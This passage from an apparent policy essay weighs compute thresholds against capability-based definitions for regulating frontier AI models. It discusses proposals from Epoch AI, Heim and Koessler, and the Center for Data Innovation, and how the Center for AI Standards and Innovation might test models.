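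But changing the number may not be enough. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would work if pre-training methods were merely becoming more efficient, but developers are now adding new stages of training whose effects nobody understands well. The agency should therefore also be able to change what it counts, or replace compute with another measure. Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods, but advised against using it in regulation because researchers hadn't agreed on how to calculate it.

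The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a federal definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop in consultation with industry. The think tank objects that two models with identical abilities can face different rules because one developer trained a large model from scratch and the other distilled or compressed an existing one. It calls covering models that pose no catastrophic risk a "compliance tax" on their developers.

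The proposal would make a technical agency responsible for a technical question, and a public definition would improve on the classified threshold of 2026. But the government would lose its early warning of training runs unless it kept a compute threshold for notification. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the definition to keep the category "relatively small". That makes sense if only a few models are dangerous. But if two hundred models could help someone make a pathogen in 2030, a definition designed to stay small would have to leave out most of the models that a capability-based definition should cover.

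Congress could adopt the proposal together with a public screen like De Mooy's, and use capability tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to decide whether the costlier duties apply. Rules on security and whistleblowers could depend on the company rather than the model, since they cover all of a company's models. The center would still need skilled testers and access to the models. The 10^26 threshold could stay in force while the center wrote the tests.
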